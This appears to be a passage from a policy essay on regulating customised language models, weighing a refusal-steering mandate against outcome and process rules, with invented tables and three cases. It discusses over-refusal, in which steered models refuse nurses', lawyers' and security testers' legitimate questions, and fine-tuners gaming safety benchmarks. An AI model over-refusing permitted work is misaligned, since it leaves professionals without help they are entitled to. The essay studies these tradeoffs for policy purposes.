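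In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) oppose uniform design standards for AI in general, but would accept a narrow technical rule where the best practice for a specific problem is obvious. Their example is a rule that a chatbot must give details of a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm themselves. Steering is not yet an obvious best practice, because nobody can predict which models it will make worse.

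### Objections to a technique rule, and the replies

A rule that names a method can become outdated. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms which must use one technology lose the incentive to look for a cheaper one. A legislator writing in late 2024 might well have named SafetyLock, which looked close to perfect on its makers' models but was later much less effective on other people's. Supporters can reply that a regulator could keep a list of approved methods and accept anything equivalent. But the only sound way to judge equivalence is to compare results, so the rule would then require an outcome and only recommend a method.

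To answer the box-ticking objection, the rule would have to require a minimum effect on the model's answers, because an operator can set a vector's strength too low to matter. An inspector would again need a test to check that effect.

How much over-refusal matters depends on who uses the model. It harms medical, legal and security workers most. A nurse asks about fatal doses, a court translator works on threats and confessions, and a security tester needs working attack code. Suppose that steering cuts the harmful-response rate from 11 to 5 per cent and makes the model refuse 2 per cent more harmless questions. The table shows the effect on two invented services over a month.

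| Service | Harmless questions | Harmful requests | Extra harmless questions refused | Harmful answers prevented | Refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff assistant | 10,000 | 10 | 200 | 0.6 | about 330 |
| Public chatbot popular with misusers | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | about 3 |

The public chatbot's operator would probably accept this tradeoff. The hospital might not, unless the harmful answer was very dangerous and staff who were refused could easily find the information they needed elsewhere. A rule could exempt verified professionals by letting the host turn the vector off for their accounts. The host would then have to verify their identities, and a stolen hospital login would become more valuable.

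Williams and colleagues note that regulatory burdens often fall hardest on small firms, which may leave the market or ignore the rule. Steering itself adds little to that burden, and the computing needed to test it is also modest. If an 8-billion-weight model writes 500 tokens in response to each of the 5,335 prompts in SafeTune's safety and over-refusal tests, it performs about

(16 × 10⁹) × 500 × 5,335 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁶

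operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute in the earlier example of fine-tuning on 10 million tokens. The judges add more, but the main expense is probably people who can label answers and understand a bad result. A large company has such people, while a firm of five may not.

Finally, requiring a steering vector could falsely reassure users. A buyer who sees that a model is "steered as the law requires" may drop an external classifier that was preventing more harmful responses than the steering does. Coglianese and Crum make a related complaint about the word "guardrail", which suggests that nobody needs to keep watch once the barrier is up. A label that gave the harmful-response rate before and after steering and listed the untested harms would be less misleading. But that label would also depend on testing, so requiring a particular technique doesn't remove the need to measure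 its effects.

### An outcome rule and its weak point

An outcome rule avoids most of these problems. A deployer could use steering, weight restoration, a classifier or better training data, and switch when a better method appeared. Legislators would not have to define steering. A customised model that had lost no safety would need no repair, but a technique rule would still require one.

The weak point of outcome rules is the test. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns regulators not to treat such rules as a cure-all, though he does not reject them, and urges close attention to enforcement and unintended effects. His standard example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. He discusses the case in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*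 (2015).

A fine-tuner can game a language-model benchmark without special software by training on the published prompts, or on similar ones, until the model refuses them. They can also inflate the score by accident, since trying ten repairs and keeping the one that scores best partly selects for luck. Hidden prompts help with both problems, but they don't stop results from depending on the judge. A single judge can turn the adapter's apparent gain on one model family into a loss. A firm should not be fined because a regulator picked the Llama judge over the Qwen one.

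Coglianese and Crum think that outcome tests will often fail for general-purpose AI, because the results that matter are too numerous, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor. They accept such tests for narrow tasks. An AI-assisted brake, for instance, can take the same test as any other brake. The invented clinical certificate is closer to the brake than to a general-purpose chatbot, because it covers three named harms, one group of users and one language. An outcome rule could work there if people check the labels. There is no comparable test for a rule that every customised model must be "as safe as its base".

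### A process rule and its weak point

A process rule for customised models could follow the US rules on food safety. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant lists what could go wrong at every stage, identifies the points where it can control the danger, sets a limit for each point, and decides what to do when a reading exceeds the limit. Plants do not need prior approval for their plans, but inspectors can read the plans and records and take their own samples.

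A fine-tuning firm could do much the same:

1. List the hazards, including weaker refusal, over-refusal and the harms specific to its field.
2. Check the training data, the finished checkpoint and the system as users will meet it, with its tools and standing instruction.
3. Set limits for each check before seeing the results.
4. Repair any model that fails and test it again, or withhold it.
5. Keep the checkpoint's hash, the test results and the reason for the decision.

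The inspector's equivalent of a meat sample is a set of hidden prompts.

There is some evidence that such rules work elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the food rules took effect, and lower toxic air pollution in states that required factories to plan how to prevent it. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because food safety and factory emissions are easier to measure than a chatbot's safety.

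Process rules can produce paperwork instead of safety. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but does not require them to follow it. The essential part of a rule for customised models is therefore the duty to repair or withhold a failing model. Audits can also be too infrequent. US rules on chemical plants require a compliance audit every three years. On that schedule, a start-up that released a checkpoint every week would release about 150 between audits. Its release software would have to generate records automatically so that an inspector could check any week.

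Unreliable tests also weaken a process rule, since step 4 depends on them, but the rule relies less on any single score. If two judges disagree, the firm can have people read the answers and record what they found, whereas under a strict outcome rule the official judge's score would decide. The firm can also add questions that no public benchmark contains. If it chooses an easy test to avoid finding faults, the inspector may catch this with the hidden prompts.

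On present evidence, this suits most businesses best. Steering remains one permitted repair, and a firm would keep it only if its model performed better with the vector than without it.

### Who has argued for duties on fine-tuners

We found no publication that calls for a law requiring steering, and none that argues specifically against one. Our search was short and did not cover companies' submissions to governments, so such a call may exist. The published debate is about whether people who fine-tune models should have any safety duties.

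Stanford HAI urges policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on downstream use, information sharing and risk reduction. It also wants developers to invest more in preventing the damage that fine-tuning does, but neither recommendation includes a specific method.

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would begin with voluntary guidance, then require the original developers to account for likely modifications when they assess risk. A developer could, for example, leave a safety margin, monitor fine-tuning through its own service, or tell customers which changes are dangerous. They would place duties directly on fine-tuners later, if modified models continued to cause harm. They admit that verified cases of such harm are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace harm to a modification.

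Their list of possible duties includes the closest thing to a steering mandate in this literature. A fine-tuner who had altered a model's original safeguards might have to add new ones, such as further safety training. Steering or a classifier would presumably also qualify.

They also sketch who would be covered. The original model must already be regulated, and the fine-tuner must either have intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or have some other reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk. Anyone who met these conditions would register and show that the risk had stayed acceptable or that they had reduced it.

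This test would spare most ordinary customisers, as intended, but the word "knowingly" gives firms a reason not to check their models. Ordinary drift is accidental, so a firm that doesn't check its model won't learn that the safeguards have weakened. The "other reason to believe" condition covers some of these firms, such as those warned by the original developer. Requiring a basic check after every fine-tune would cover them more reliably.

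Relying only on the original developer has its own problems. Williams and colleagues note that the regulator might then have no way to act against a harmful modification. They also note that many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models. A cautious developer might also forbid useful changes.

#### Could a weak rule make models less safe?

Putting the whole duty on fine-tuners could backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a base developer and a fine-tuner who invest in safety one after the other and share the revenue. A small example with invented numbers shows how it happens. Let b be the level of safety the base developer reaches and F the final level after the fine-tuner's work. If safer products earn more, the two split the revenue equally and the cost of safety rises with its square, their profits can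 be written as

base developer: F − b²

fine-tuner: F − (F − b)²

With no rule, the fine-tuner always adds 0.5 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost more than it earns. The base developer knows this and does best by choosing b = 0.5, so the product ends at F = 1. Now suppose the law requires fine-tuners to reach 0.8, which is below the product's current level. The base developer can then stop investing and leave the fine-tuner to supply the full 0.8.

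| Rule | Base developer's safety | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Base developer must reach 0.6 and fine-tuner 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Suitable safety minimums for both parties raise safety and both their profits, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues find the same two effects in a model that also includes performance.

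The result points to a possible risk but is not a forecast, because it assumes that customers pay more for safety and that everyone obeys the rule. The simple version also assumes that a fine-tuner can only add safety, when the problem with customised models is that fine-tuning often removes it. Still, it is plausible that a base developer would have less reason to spend money on safety training that survives fine-tuning if every customiser had to install a safety vector. That favours pairing any duty on customisers with one on base developers, such as publishing a tested repair for each base family.

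### Designs between a mandate and no rule

A rule that requires a particular technique needs uniform conditions, which a hosting service has, so the service could steer customers' models by default. A fixed default would still make some models worse. To avoid that, the host could test each model with and without the steering vector at upload, turn it on only where it helps, and let customers opt out for a stated reason, such as a security company's authorised testing. The host would record the test and any opt-out, and a regulator could read those records.

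Under a comply-or-explain rule, a deployer would either apply steering or publish its reason for not doing so. This would cost firms little and let them adopt better methods. However, the rule depends on informative explanations, and "steering is unsuitable for our product" would be too vague. A useful explanation would give test results with and without steering and name the safeguard the firm uses instead. The rule also works only if customers read the explanations and can choose another supplier, so it suits sales to hospitals and banks better than free consumer apps.

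Legislators could also reward steering with legal protection. Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, already expects people to take reasonable care, and Williams and colleagues note that official guidance could influence how courts judge that care. A statute could go further and presume that a deployer who steered its model had taken reasonable care. Without also requiring the deployer to pass a test, this presumption would be a mistake, because it would protect a firm whose steering vector had made the model worse. Injured people already struggle to prove fault when the developer holds all the information. The opposite presumption, that a deployer is responsible unless it can produce its test records, would encourage testing without favouring any method.

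A duty limited to high-risk uses has wider support in theory. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that lawmakers like technical thresholds such as compute because they are easy to measure, but that these thresholds do not correspond to any application of concern. It recommends regulating applications and their effects. As a first test, Coglianese and Crum ask whether a human doing the same task would face risk regulation, as a pharmacist would but someone recommending films would not.

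Refusal steering is a poor fit for rules that cover only high-risk uses. The fields on the European high-risk list, such as hiring and credit, mainly raise worries about bias and error, which a refusal vector does not address. Requests for malware or poisons are more likely to reach a general assistant, which may not be on the list at all. It makes sense to require testing and repair for high-risk uses, but a steering requirement would often apply where steering helps least.

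### Three cases

#### A hospital that uses a hosted fine-tuning service

The hospital sends clinical notes to a provider, which trains the model and keeps the weights. A rule requiring steering would have to apply to the provider, because the hospital has no access to the activations. The provider could comply easily, but its general-purpose steering vector might make the model refuse the nurse's question about fatal doses, and the provider would be unlikely to notice.

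Under an outcome rule, the hospital could test the model by sending it ordinary messages. The hospital knows which questions its staff ask and which answers would be dangerous, so it can write a better test than the provider can. But it cannot fix the failures it finds, so its contract would have to require the provider to fix them.

A process rule can divide the work accordingly. The provider runs its general safety tests after every fine-tune and blocks models that fail, while the hospital supplies clinical questions and decides whether the model is fit for its wards. Since the harms are few and both parties have staff to check the labels, the rule could include firm numerical limits. Default steering makes more sense here than in the other two cases, provided that the hospital sees results with and without it.

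#### A start-up that serves an open-weight model

Suppose five people have fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to help small law firms, and run it on rented servers. They could satisfy a rule requiring a particular technique in an afternoon by applying a published adapter. They would know they had obeyed the law, but not whether the model was safer or had started refusing legitimate requests, such as summarising a murder trial.

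They would learn more from an outcome rule, but it would depend on a benchmark that may have little to do with legal work. If their model was as close to the limit as the invented hospital models, they would need about 1,800 labelled answers to show that it passed. A firm this size might have to pay an outside laboratory to test every release.

A scaled-down process rule is more realistic for the start-up. It would run a public benchmark on each release, add a few hundred questions from its own field, have a person read the failures, and record which repair it chose and why. The computing is affordable, and the base developer could reduce the remaining cost by publishing a tested vector with instructions. The regulator would be less certain than it is with the hospital, but it could ask for more as the firm grew, or sooner if the firm reported a serious incident.

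#### A hobbyist who publishes a checkpoint

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a small model to write adventure stories and uploads it to a public repository. A rule requiring steering could make the hobbyist include a safety edit in the model file or a steering vector beside it. Anyone who downloads the model can discard either, so the rule would protect only people who want the safer version. It would help those who would never think to look for a repair, but a repository could provide the same benefit by offering a safety adapter for the base model family alongside every model fine-tuned from it.

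An outcome rule would make hobbyists responsible for a test they may not know how to run. A process rule would require records that no inspector is likely to read. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models of all kinds when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. Testing each with 5,335 prompts would produce about 4.8 billion answers. A repository could more sensibly test the most downloaded language models, display the results, and warn users that the rest are untested.

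A legal duty on hobbyists would therefore require some effort from many people and catch few of the dangerous models. It would be especially unlikely to catch those whose makers removed refusal on purpose. To stop people from publishing such checkpoints of highly capable models, legislators would have to prohibit publication directly and require repositories to take them down.
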